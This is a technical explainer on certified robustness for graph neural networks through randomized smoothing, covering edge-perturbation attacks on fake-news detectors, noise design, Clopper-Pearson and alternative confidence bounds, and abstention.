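# Certified predictions for graph classifiers from sampled votes: randomized smoothing, Clopper-Pearson bounds and abstention

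## What problem does a certified prediction on a graph solve?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the input, and the most common label becomes the answer. If that label wins by a large enough margin, the answer provably stays the same under any change below a certain size. Researchers first developed the method for images. On graphs, it gives the number of connections an attacker can add or remove without changing the prediction.

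A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In node classification, some nodes have known labels and the task is to predict the rest. The usual tool is a graph neural network (GNN), which predicts labels by passing information along the edges.

### A fake-news detector as a graph

*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of this kind, in which the nodes are Twitter users and news posts, and an edge means that a user shared a post. One of its two datasets connects 276,277 users to 581 posts with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A GNN trained on the labelled posts classifies the others as fake or real, using both their text and who shared them.

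A toy version shows the weak spot. Give each user a suspicion score, and let the detector call a post fake when the average score of its sharers exceeds 0.5. A fake post has three sharers, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the average is 0.8. Now accounts with a long record of sharing real news, and a score of 0.1 each, share the post too. After one such share the average is about 0.63, after two it is 0.52, and after three it is 0.45 and the post passes as real. Nobody touched its text. (A real GNN passes along lists of numbers with learned weights, and repeats the exchange over two or more rounds, so that users also absorb information from the other posts they shared.)

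If the post had thirty sharers with the same average of 0.8, the attacker would need 23 extra shares. Posts with few edges are easier targets, as Wang, Dou and colleagues found when they used accounts with a clean record to attack a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common GNN that takes a weighted average over neighbours. The model misclassified 30% of the targeted fake posts that had fewer than ten shares and 6% of those with a hundred or more. In their main experiment, 170 accounts added at most five shares each, and the GCN misclassified 92% of the targeted fake posts, compared with 45% when accounts shared target posts at random. Two other GNN designs misclassified 33% and 28%. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) reports that added sharing also misleads detectors built on other kinds of social graph.

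The same weakness appears outside fake news detection. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-ran seven attacks under uniform conditions. On Cora, a small citation graph with 2,708 nodes, the best attack changed a GCN's prediction for 32% of the target nodes by altering a single edge. On a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, it was 37% with one edge and 59% with five. The one-edge rates are high, but none of these rates are estimates for the whole graph, because the targets were all correctly classified beforehand and were deliberately mixed, with extra weight on the easiest and hardest nodes.

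### An attack as a few flipped entries

Proving anything about such attacks requires a precise description of them. We can represent the graph as a binary vector *s* with one entry for each pair of nodes, which is 1 if an edge joins the pair and 0 if not. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this the structure vector in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*. For Cora, it has about 3.7 million entries, of which about five thousand are 1. If the attacker can change only one node's connections, a shorter vector with that node's pairs is enough.

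An attack is a second binary vector *δ* of the same length, with a 1 wherever the attacker changes an entry. The attacked graph is *s* ⊕ *δ*, where ⊕ (exclusive or) flips the marked entries. The number of 1s in *δ* is the number of edges added or deleted, and the attacker's budget limits that number. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) sets separate limits for additions and deletions. Separate limits suit the fake-news case, where the platform may keep a record of a share after the user deletes it, so the attacker can realistically only add edges.

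Text and other node features stay fixed in this setting. So does the model: the attacker changes the graph after training, which the literature calls an evasion attack. (An attacker who corrupts the graph before training carries out a poisoning attack.)

### Tested defences and proved ones

Most defences for GNNs are based on a pattern in known attacks. One popular defence deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to insert such edges. An attacker who knows this can consider only edges that the defence won't delete. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed attacks tailored to each of seven popular defences. All seven lost a large part of their reported robustness, and some did worse than a GCN with no defence.

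In a newer benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on Cora and two similar graphs, cutting the average success rate of one-edge attacks to about 5%. But the benchmark leaves out attacks tailored to a particular defence, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had already used such attacks to weaken seven defences, including GNNGuard.

A node can also appear safe only because earlier attacks did not search well enough. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) attacked nodes one at a time on a version of Cora, with up to ten edge changes per node. The strongest earlier attack failed on 16 nodes. The paper's evolutionary search, which breeds and mutates sets of edge changes, failed on only 2, so at least 14 of the nodes that withstood the earlier attack were vulnerable.

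A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is robust, since a better search may still succeed. A successful attack gives an upper limit on robustness, because the prediction is not safe against as many changes as that attack used. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no attack within a stated budget changes the prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A node without a certificate may still be robust.

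Trying every attack would give such a proof, but for a binary input and a black-box model this means checking exponentially many predictions (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019, *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*). On Cora there are 6.7 trillion ways to flip two entries, and more than 10³⁰ ways to flip five. Another approach is to analyse the inside of the network, but the resulting proof tends to work for only a few model designs. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes certified guarantees as "a sought-after but still limited goal" in fields such as fraud detection, where real attackers adapt.

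### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing gets around both obstacles by changing which classifier the proof is about. Start with any ordinary model that assigns a class to a node, such as the GNN in the detector. This is the base classifier, *f*. Let *ε* be a random binary vector that marks which entries the noise flips. The smoothed classifier, *g*, returns the class that *f* is most likely to predict on the noisy graph:

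*g*(*s*) = the class *c* with the largest Pr[ *f*(*s* ⊕ *ε*) = *c* ]

The certificate applies only to *g*. The GNN on its own is as fragile as before, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to use the majority vote as the detector's output.

A vote over random copies of a graph is harder to manipulate than a single prediction because the attacker can influence only some of the votes. Suppose the noise flips each entry with probability 0.3, and the attacker adds one edge. That edge appears in 30% of random copies of the original graph and 70% of random copies of the attacked graph. The noise affects every other entry the same way in both cases. The copies of the two graphs can therefore be paired so that 60% of the pairs are identical, with the edge present in both copies in 30% of the pairs and absent from both in another 30%. The base classifier votes the same way on identical copies,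 so the attacker can influence only the remaining 40% of the votes.

If "fake" had 95% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 55% and still wins. This holds for whichever edge the attacker picks, and we don't need to know how the GNN works to show it. The guarantee depends on the margin, because if "fake" had only 60% of the votes to begin with, it could drop to 20% and lose.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the same intuition for images, where large random changes "drown out" small adversarial ones. More noise makes the copies of the two graphs harder to tell apart, but it also destroys information that the base classifier needs to vote correctly. A flip probability of 0.3 would add more than a million random edges to a real graph like Cora, so practical schemes use a much lower probability for adding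 an edge than for deleting one. The pairing argument is also cruder than necessary, and an exact calculation gives a stronger guarantee from the same vote.

That calculation gives the certified radius, the largest number of edge additions or deletions that provably cannot change the smoothed prediction. If a post labelled "fake" has a radius of 3, changing any three or fewer edges in the part of the graph open to attack cannot make *g* return another label.

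### From a count to a probability

The definition of *g* uses exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a GNN of realistic size because the noise can produce too many different graphs. The operator has to estimate these probabilities from a sample.

Suppose the detector runs on 1,000 random graphs and votes "fake" on 900 of them. The runs are independent, and each has the same unknown probability *p* of producing a "fake" vote, so the number of "fake" votes follows a binomial distribution. The best estimate of *p* is 0.9, but the true value could be somewhat lower if the sample happened to produce unusually many "fake" votes. A proof that relied on 0.9 would then be unsound.

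A confidence interval excludes the values of *p* that fit the count too badly. If *p* were 0.87, a count of 900 or more would come up in fewer than one run in 300. Whether that is rare enough to exclude 0.87 depends on how much risk the operator accepts. The smallest remaining value is the lower bound, and the proof uses it in place of 0.9. Certification mostly needs one-sided bounds like this one: a lower bound on the leading class's probability and an upper bound on a rival's.

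The error allowance, *α*, is the accepted risk that sampling error makes a certificate invalid. Cohen and colleagues mostly used 0.001, which means that the procedure goes wrong in at most one run in a thousand over repeated draws of the random graphs. It does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. If the bounds hold, no attack within the radius succeeds, and if they fail, the stated radius may be too large.

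### The procedure in six steps

For one node, the whole method runs as follows.

1. Draw a number of random graphs, by flipping entries of the structure vector with fixed probabilities.
2. Run the base classifier on each of them and count the votes for each class.
3. Turn the counts into bounds on the class probabilities. The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes from the exact binomial distribution.
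4. Correct for the number of bounds. Each has its own chance of being wrong, so several bounds together must share the error allowance.
5. Check whether the bounds establish which class leads. If they do, return that class; if they don't, abstain, which means returning no class at all.
6. Compute the certified radius, by finding how many edge changes the leading class survives in the worst case that the bounds allow.

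Steps 3 and 4 happen together in practice, since the corrected allowance goes straight into the formula for each bound. Only step 2 involves the GNN, and it uses only the predicted class. Bojchevski and colleagues stress that they therefore don't need to analyze how information moves between nodes inside the network, and that the same procedure works for any GNN. The drawback is that the model has to run on every sampled graph.

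### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of research on privacy. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database, so that changing one record can shift the distribution of results only slightly. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and obtained the first certificates that scaled to large image classifiers. Cohen and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with one that certifies a larger radius, and proved that, for Gaussian noise, the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger one still. Both methods were for continuous inputs. Lee and colleagues then gave the first equally tight certificates for discrete inputs, where the attacker changes a limited number of entries. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified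 Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, applied smoothing to graph structure for the task of dividing a network into densely connected groups. In the same year Bojchevski and colleagues certified GNNs, using separate noise levels for edges and non-edges and a much faster calculation of the radius. Wang, Jia and colleagues followed in 2021 with a tight certificate for classifying nodes and whole graphs under a single noise level. They present it as the first for any GNN, which seems to conflict with the earlier work by Bojchevski and colleagues. The method has changed little since. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) applies it to GNNs that use large language models, with 10,000 sampled graphs and Clopper-Pearson bounds at 95% confidence.

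## How are the random graphs drawn and the votes counted?

The first two steps of the procedure form a loop, which Cohen and colleagues wrote as a short function for images. On a graph, each pass goes like this:

1. For each entry of the structure vector *s*, draw a random bit that is 1 with the chosen flip probability. The draws are independent, and together they form the noise vector *ε*.
2. Flip the marked entries to get the noisy graph *s* ⊕ *ε*. In an undirected graph each pair of nodes has one entry, so an edge can't vanish in one direction only.
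3. Run the base classifier on the noisy graph, leaving the node features as they were.
4. For each node of interest, add one vote to the count of the predicted class, then throw the noisy graph away.

Every pass starts from the original graph, so the noise doesn't build up and one node's votes are independent of each other. All votes have equal weight, so a GNN score of 0.51 for "fake" counts as much as a score of 0.99.

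Suppose the noise deletes each share of the toy post with probability 0.4 and adds none. The three sharers had suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so any copy with at least one share left has an average score of 0.7 or more, and the detector votes "fake". All three shares are deleted in 0.4³ = 6.4% of copies, where we assume the detector votes "real". The detector should therefore vote "fake" on about 936 of 1,000 copies.

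### One graph, a vote for every node

A GNN labels all the nodes in a single run, so one noisy graph yields a vote for each node. Bojchevski and colleagues ran many of their tests on Cora-ML, a citation graph similar to Cora, with 2,810 nodes and seven classes. For this graph, the loop produces a table of counts with 2,810 rows and seven columns, and certifying a node uses only its row. Votes for different nodes on the same noisy graph are correlated, since deleting one edge may make the votes for two neighbours wrong, but this correlation does not invalidate a statement about a single node.

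The same noisy graphs can be used for every node only if the whole graph is randomized. In their 2021 certificate, Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who can add or remove only the target node's own connections, and their noise is limited to those connections too. Each node therefore needs its own noisy graphs, so their 100 test nodes, at 10,000 samples each, need a million runs of the GNN. Bojchevski and colleagues also use a million runs, but these serve every node at once, and the resulting guarantee covers edge changes anywhere in the graph.

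### Uniform noise swamps a sparse graph

The simplest noise flips every entry with the same probability, so that *p+* = *p−*. This works poorly for real graphs because nearly all of their entries are 0. The largest connected part of Cora-ML, for example, has 7,981 edges and about 3.9 million pairs of nodes without an edge, so even a small flip probability can add far more edges than the graph had.

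Bojchevski and colleagues give an example with a flip probability of 1% on a graph of 2,810 nodes, where the average node has 6 neighbours. Multiplying 0.01 by 2,810² gives about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node. (This counts each pair in both directions. Counting each edge once gives about 39,500, but each node still gains 28 false neighbours.) About five out of six neighbours in the noisy graph are therefore false.

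Wang and colleagues use much more noise. They keep each entry with probability 0.7, which means *p+* = *p−* = 0.3. Their version of Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, so an average node has 4 neighbours and 2,703 non-neighbours. The noise adds 0.3 × 2,703 ≈ 811 false neighbours and leaves about 3 real ones.

False neighbours make a GNN's predictions worse because it relies on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class. A paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks, so averaging over its neighbours makes its class easier to identify. Averaging over 811 random papers gives roughly the average of the whole collection, which is nearly the same for every node.

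### Separate probabilities for edges and non-edges

The remedy of Bojchevski and colleagues is to let the flip probability depend on the entry:

Pr[ entry *i* flips ] = *p−* if *sᵢ* = 1, and *p+* if *sᵢ* = 0

They call this noise sparsity-aware because an operator can set it to delete a large share of the few real edges while adding hardly any false ones. In one of their tests on Cora-ML, which also perturbs the node features, the edge noise has *p−* = 0.4 and *p+* = 0.00002. A noisy copy of the graph keeps about 4,800 real edges and gains about 79 false ones.

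What does the operator give up by adding so few edges? The earlier pairing argument gives part of the answer. An edge that the attacker adds appears in a share *p+* of the copies of the original graph and 1 − *p−* of the copies of the attacked one. If *p+* + *p−* is at most 1, a share *p+* + *p−* of the pairs can be identical, so the attacker can influence at most

1 − *p+* − *p−*

of the votes. The result for a single deleted edge is the same. With both probabilities at 0.3, this gives the 40% found earlier. With both at 0.01 it gives 98%, so uniform noise of 1% ruins the graph and still offers almost no protection.

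Only the sum of the two probabilities matters here, and raising it through deletions disturbs the graph much less than raising it through additions. But this is true only when the attacker changes a single edge. Suppose the noise only deletes edges, with *p−* = 0.8, and the attacker adds four edges. All four are deleted in 0.8⁴ = 41% of the copies. The other 59% contain at least one edge that never appears in any copy of the original graph, so the original vote gives no information about how the base classifier behaves on them. Under this noise, no node can have a certified radius above three additions, even if its vote is unanimous.

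That is a serious limit because most known attacks on GNNs add edges more often than they delete them, as Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AuditVotes*. Bojchevski and colleagues address this limit by noting that the graph in hand may already contain the attacker's edges, in which case the clean graph is a few deletions away and a certificate against deletions covers it. Lai and colleagues instead raise *p+* until the noise produces edges like the attacker's.

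The table compares these settings for an average node. The last three columns follow from the sizes of the graphs and the formula above.

| Noise | Graph | *p+* | *p−* | False neighbours added | Real neighbours kept | Votes one edge change can influence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1% | Cora-ML | 0.01 | 0.01 | 28 | 5.6 | 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cora | 0.3 | 0.3 | 811 | 2.8 | 40% |
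| Bojchevski and colleagues, joint test | Cora-ML | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 3.4 | 60% |
| Lai and colleagues, deletions only | Cora-ML | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 20% |
| Lai and colleagues, with additions | Cora-ML | 0.2 | 0.6 | 561 | 2.3 | 20% |

The last two rows give the same protection against a single edge change, but differ greatly in accuracy and sampling time. With deletions only, the smoothed GCN of Lai and colleagues classified 78% of the test nodes correctly without an attack. With additions, it classified 14% correctly, about what one would get by giving every node the same one of the seven labels. Homophily had dropped from 0.85 to 0.17, close to what random pairing would produce. The denser graphs also raised the sampling time from 21 seconds to 573. PubMed, a citation graph, has 19,717 nodes and 44,000 edges. The same noise would add about 39 million edges to each copy, and the run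 failed for lack of memory.

### When the noise erases the graph

At *p+* = *p−* = 0.5, each entry of the noisy graph is 1 with probability one half, whether or not the original graph had an edge there. Noisy copies of the original and attacked graphs therefore have the same distribution, so an attacker can't influence the prediction by changing edges. But the GNN can't learn anything from the edges either, so it has to classify each node by its features alone. Wang and colleagues tested this setting and found the same certified accuracy for every number of edge changes.

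The same thing happens whenever *p+* + *p−* = 1, not only when both are one half. With *p+* = 0.1 and *p−* = 0.9, for example, an edge survives with probability 0.1, and a missing edge appears with the same probability. The sum in the last row of the table, 0.8, is fairly close to 1.

A related method without random noise has the same problem. It divides the graph's edges among many separately trained GNNs and has them vote, so changing one edge affects only one vote. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that on Cora-ML, with more than 50 groups, hardly any nodes are still connected within a group. The GNNs then perform like a plain neural network that ignores edges, which, they note, is already robust to edge changes. Smoothed GNNs should be compared with such a network too. If a smoothed GNN is no more accurate,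 the operator could use the plain network instead and get an unlimited radius.

To counter heavy noise, Lai and colleagues propose rewiring the noisy graph before each vote, using a similarity score computed from the features of each pair of nodes. The rewiring removes as many edges as the noise is expected to have added, starting with the least plausible, and adds as many as the noise is expected to have deleted, starting with the most plausible. The rewiring step and the GNN together count as one base classifier, so the certificate applies unchanged. With their best similarity score, accuracy on Cora-ML without an attack rose from 14% to 75%.

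That is a large gain, but some of it probably comes from using the features a second time. The rewired graphs had a homophily of 0.92, higher than the original's 0.85, so they can't simply be the original graph with the noise removed. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the rewiring contributes less when node features are missing or uninformative. Operators often use a graph because their features are weak, and in that case they should expect a smaller gain.

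### Two batches of samples

Cohen and colleagues use separate samples to choose which class to certify and to estimate how probable that class is. They first draw a small batch and pick the class with the most votes as the candidate. They then discard those votes and estimate the candidate's probability from a large batch of new samples. If they used the same votes for both steps, the luck that put a class ahead would also inflate its estimated probability.

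Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples for the first batch and 100,000 for the second. For graphs, Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 and 1,000,000. In both cases, the first batch adds only 0.1% to the number of samples.

The first batch can be small because choosing the wrong candidate there does little harm. If two classes have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely class gets more votes about 2% of the time in a batch of 100, and less than once in a billion times in a batch of 1,000. When that happens, the wrong candidate's share in the large batch will almost certainly be near 0.4. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound above one half, so it returns no class, and the operator loses a certificate that the node qualified for. A false certificate would also require a much less likely sampling error in the large batch.

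Some implementations skip the first batch. Wang and colleagues draw 10,000 samples once, take the class with the most votes, and compute bounds for all the classes from the same counts. This is valid if the bounds hold for every class simultaneously, because then it doesn't matter which class gets the most votes.

### Training the base classifier on noisy graphs

The certificate is valid however the base classifier was trained, but it may not be useful if the classifier has only seen clean graphs, because it may classify noisy ones poorly. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high noise levels, noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones, so an image classifier trained in the usual way can't be expected to label them correctly. They therefore train the model with the same noise they later use for the vote.

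Bojchevski and colleagues train GNNs on noisy inputs. At each training step they draw a new noisy version of the input, compute the labels, and adjust the weights to reduce the error on the training nodes. Over a run of up to 3,000 rounds, the model trains on many noisy versions and doesn't learn to depend on any one of them.

They also tried a more elaborate method that had worked for images, which trains the smoothed classifier directly. Each training step draws several noisy versions of the graph, averages the predicted class probabilities, and computes the error from the average. They compared 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 versions per step with ordinary training on clean data. Every noisy variant certified more nodes than clean training, and a single version per step did best, though the differences were small. One explanation they offer is that a single noisy graph already provides varied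 training examples, because its noise can affect the predictions for many nodes, while noise in an image affects only one prediction.

The experiment used a GCN on Cora-ML and added noise to the node features (the words in each paper), not the edges, so it is only indirect evidence about edge noise. In the same paper, edge noise lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, while feature noise improved it, much like dropout, a standard technique that randomly hides inputs during training.

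Noisy training weakens the promise that smoothing works with any model. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, object that it adds computation to training, can reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and makes smoothing harder to add to a finished model. They write about images, and on small graphs the added computation is minor. Lai and colleagues trained their GCN on noisy versions of Cora-ML in 3 to 13 seconds. The third objection applies fully to graphs, since an operator with a finished detector may have to retrain it before the votes are good enough to certify. Even retraining may not be enough, since the GCN with 14% accuracy had been trained with exactly the same noise that was used in the vote.

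## How does a vote count become a bound on a class's probability?

The base classifier's votes give only an estimate of a class's true probability *p*. The vote share *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of votes for the class across *n* noisy graphs, exceeds *p* in roughly half of all runs.

This matters most near a threshold. Under uniform noise of 0.3, where one edge change can influence 40% of the votes, a class needs a probability above 0.9 to be safe. If its true probability is 0.89, it will get more than 900 of 1,000 votes in about one run in seven.

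Clopper and Pearson (1934) start from the same problem in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, noting that a single estimate is "of little use" without a measure of its reliability. Their solution is now standard in randomized smoothing.

A lower bound can safely replace the true *p* because, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out, the probability guaranteed to the top class after an attack increases with *p*. An underestimate may weaken the certificate but can't invalidate it.

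### The value that makes the count just too surprising

For any candidate value of *p*, we can calculate how often it would produce *k* or more votes. This chance rises with *p*. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound, *L*, is the value at which it equals the error allowance *α*:

Pr[ *k* or more votes, if *p* = *L* ] = Σ (*i* from *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) *L*ⁱ (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = *α*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* graphs produce the votes. Values below *L* would produce such a high count even less often, so we exclude them. If the class gets no votes, *L* is 0.

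With ten noisy graphs and *α* = 0.05, the bounds are far below the vote shares:

| Votes out of 10 | Vote share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.741 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.606 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.493 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.393 |

The entry for nine votes is 0.606 because a class with that probability gets at least nine votes in about 5% of runs: exactly nine in 10 × 0.606⁹ × 0.394 ≈ 4.3% and all ten in 0.606¹⁰ ≈ 0.7%. Eight votes out of ten are not enough to establish at this level that the class has a majority.

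More votes bring the bound closer to the observed vote share. For the post with 900 "fake" votes out of 1,000, the bound at *α* = 0.001 is 0.867. For the earlier toy detector, we calculated the true probability of a "fake" vote by hand as 0.936. A sample with exactly 936 "fake" votes out of 1,000 gives a bound of about 0.909, which is below the true probability.

### The same bound as a beta quantile

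Nobody has to solve the equation by trial and error. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the standard shortcut through the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Let B(*q*; *a*, *b*) be the *q*-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, meaning the value that a random draw from it falls below with probability *q*. Then the lower bound *L* and the matching upper bound *U* are

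*L* = B(*α*; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1)

*U* = B(1 − *α*; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

A beta distribution appears because uniform random numbers can stand in for the runs of the base classifier. If each run is replaced with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a vote is counted whenever the number is below *p*, the vote count has the same distribution. There are *k* or more votes exactly when the *k*-th smallest of the *n* numbers is below *p*. That number follows the beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, so the chance that it is below *p* equals *α* when *p* is the *α*-quantile. In Python's SciPy library, `beta.ppf(alpha, k, n - k + 1)` computes this quantile.

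The upper bound answers the opposite question, about a rival class: how large could its probability be, given how few votes it got? It is the value at which *k* or fewer votes would occur with chance *α*. We can also get it by counting the votes against the rival. If a rival has one vote out of ten, the other nine are against it, so its upper bound is 1 − 0.606 = 0.394. A rival with no votes could still have a probability of up to 0.259. (A class that gets every vote has an upper bound of 1.)

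Wang and colleagues apply both formulas to votes on noisy graphs, after dividing *α* among the classes.

### Why the bound fails in at most a share *α* of runs

For the proof, let *p* be the true probability. The lower bound *L* is wrong when it exceeds *p*. The chance of *k* or more votes rises with the probability, so this happens only if, under *p*, the chance of getting at least the observed *k* votes is below *α*. Let *k\** be the lowest count for which that chance is below *α*. Every error then requires a count of *k\** or more, which occurs with a chance below *α*. If no count meets this condition, the bound is never wrong.

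The proof assumes that the votes are independent and have the same probability *p*. Assumptions like these are only approximately true in most applied statistics but, as Thulin notes, we can often be sure that the binomial distribution describes the data accurately. This is especially clear for smoothing, because the operator generates the noise and can make the draws independent.

The argument holds for any *n*, so a bound from ten graphs is as trustworthy as one from a million, though much less useful.

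### The ceiling for a unanimous vote

If all *n* votes go to one class, the sum in the definition has a single term, *Lⁿ*, and setting it equal to *α* gives

*L* = *α*^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 1,000 and *α* = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.9931. A single vote for another class reduces it to 0.991. Since a unanimous vote gives the highest possible bound, no node's bound can exceed 0.9931 with these settings. A node with a true probability of 0.9995 gets a unanimous vote in 61% of runs, and it then receives the same bound as a node with a true probability of 1.

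The distance between the ceiling and 1 is approximately ln(1/*α*)/*n*, so sampling ten times as many graphs shrinks it to about a tenth. The ceiling is 0.99931 for 10,000 graphs and 0.9999931 for a million. The error allowance *α* has much less effect. Cutting it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the distance, which lowers the ceiling for 1,000 graphs to 0.986.

### Two simpler formulas

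Clopper-Pearson is one of several ways to turn a count into a bound. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and also valid. It applies to the average of *n* independent quantities between 0 and 1, and limits the chance that the average exceeds its expected value by *ε* or more to *e*^(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to *α* gives a margin to subtract from the vote share:

*ε* = √( ln(1/*α*) / (2*n*) )

The usual textbook interval instead treats the vote share as normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error:

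*k*/*n* − *z* √( (*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*) / *n* )

For *α* = 0.001, *z* is 3.09. With 1,000 noisy graphs, the three methods give these lower bounds:

| Votes out of 1,000 | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| 990 | 0.976 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.941 | 1 |

Hoeffding's margin is 0.059 in every row because it depends only on *n* and *α*. It does not account for the fact that vote shares fluctuate much less when nearly all votes agree than when they are evenly split. Hoeffding would need about 73,000 unanimous votes to reach the bound that Clopper-Pearson gives for 1,000. It is still useful where there are no votes to count. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists Hoeffding's inequality and a related bound by Bernstein for smoothing methods that average continuous outputs, and Clopper-Pearson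 for those that count discrete predictions.

A worse problem with the normal interval is that its bounds are too high. A class with a true probability of 0.98 gets 990 or more votes in about 1% of runs, ten times the error allowance, yet after 990 votes the formula gives a bound above 0.98. After a unanimous vote, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bound is 1. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the opposite case, a sample with no successes, where the interval is the single point 0 even though other probabilities could have produced the same sample.

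This would often produce a false bound. If the true probability is 0.999, the vote is unanimous in 37% of runs, and each of those runs gives a bound of 1, though the operator had accepted an error in only 0.1% of runs. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, for any fixed sample size, the error rate approaches 100% as *p* approaches 1. Drawing more samples doesn't reliably help. In one of their examples the true probability is 0.005, and the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 samples but only 79.2% with 592. By symmetry, the same holds for a probability of 0.995, which is in the range we would like for a certified node.

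### Is an exact bound worth its price?

The Jeffreys interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics, is a better approximation than the normal interval. In effect, it adds half a vote to each side before taking the beta quantile. For 1,000 unanimous votes at *α* = 0.001, it gives a lower bound of 0.9946, slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson. But a class with a probability just below 0.9946 gets a unanimous vote in about 0.45% of runs, so the bound can fail more than four times as often as the operator allowed. Brown and colleagues recognise that the Jeffreys limit is too high for unanimous counts, and their modified version uses the Clopper-Pearson value instead.

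Even so, Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the error rate must never exceed *α*. An interval with the right error rate on average over all values of *p* is reasonable for a survey. A certificate needs the stricter guarantee because the operator of a fake-news detector can't choose the true value of *p* for a particular post, and it may well be one at which the approximation fails.

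Some exact two-sided intervals are better than Clopper-Pearson intervals, but they gain their advantage by dividing the error unequally between the two ends. A one-sided bound has error at only one end, so it can't be improved this way. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that among deterministic intervals, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals are the shortest possible.

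The exact Clopper-Pearson bound is also only slightly looser than good approximate bounds at the sample sizes used in smoothing. Thulin calculated that, with n sampled graphs, the one-sided exact bound is on average about 1/(2*n) further from the true probability, which is 0.0005 for 1,000 graphs and 0.0000005 for a million.

### Where the conservatism comes from

A vote on *n* graphs can have only *n* + 1 results, from 0 votes to *n*, so the lower bound can take only *n* + 1 values. The true probability can be anything between 0 and 1, and for nearly every true probability in that range the error rate is strictly below *α*.

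With ten graphs, *α* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.60, the bound is too high if the class gets nine votes (0.606) or ten (0.741). This happens in 4.6% of runs, close to the 5% allowed. If *p* is 0.61, the bound from nine votes is correct, and only a unanimous vote leads to an error, which happens in 0.7% of runs. If *p* is 0.75, even a unanimous vote gives a correct bound, so the procedure never fails. A plot of the success rate against *p* is therefore sawtooth-shaped. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) attributes this pattern to the count being discrete and finds it with every method that computes an interval from the count alone.

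When *p* is above the unanimous ceiling, the bound is correct in 100% of runs. Voráček shows this for 100 samples at *α* = 0.001, where it applies to every *p* above 0.93. The operator accepted a small risk of error for these nodes but gets no tighter bound in return. In image classification with Gaussian noise, the certified radius grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Voráček attributes the sharp drop at the end of published robustness curves to the ceiling, which limits the radius that can be certified even though many images may qualify for a much larger one.

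### Using up the allowance with one extra random draw

If the problem is that the count takes only whole values, we can compute the bound from a continuous quantity instead. W. L. Stevens proposed this in 1950, and Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, explains it as adding a random fraction to the count, so that nine votes might become 9.37.

Voráček brings the idea to randomized smoothing. After the vote, the operator draws one more number, *w*, uniformly between 0 and 1. The randomized lower bound is the value *L* that satisfies

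Pr[ more than *k* votes ] + *w* · Pr[ exactly *k* votes ] = *α*

where both probabilities are computed with *p* = *L*. At *w* = 1 this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for *k* votes, and at *w* = 0 it is the bound for *k* + 1 votes. With nine votes out of ten, the result therefore lies somewhere between 0.606 and 0.741. It is never worse than the ordinary bound and almost always better.

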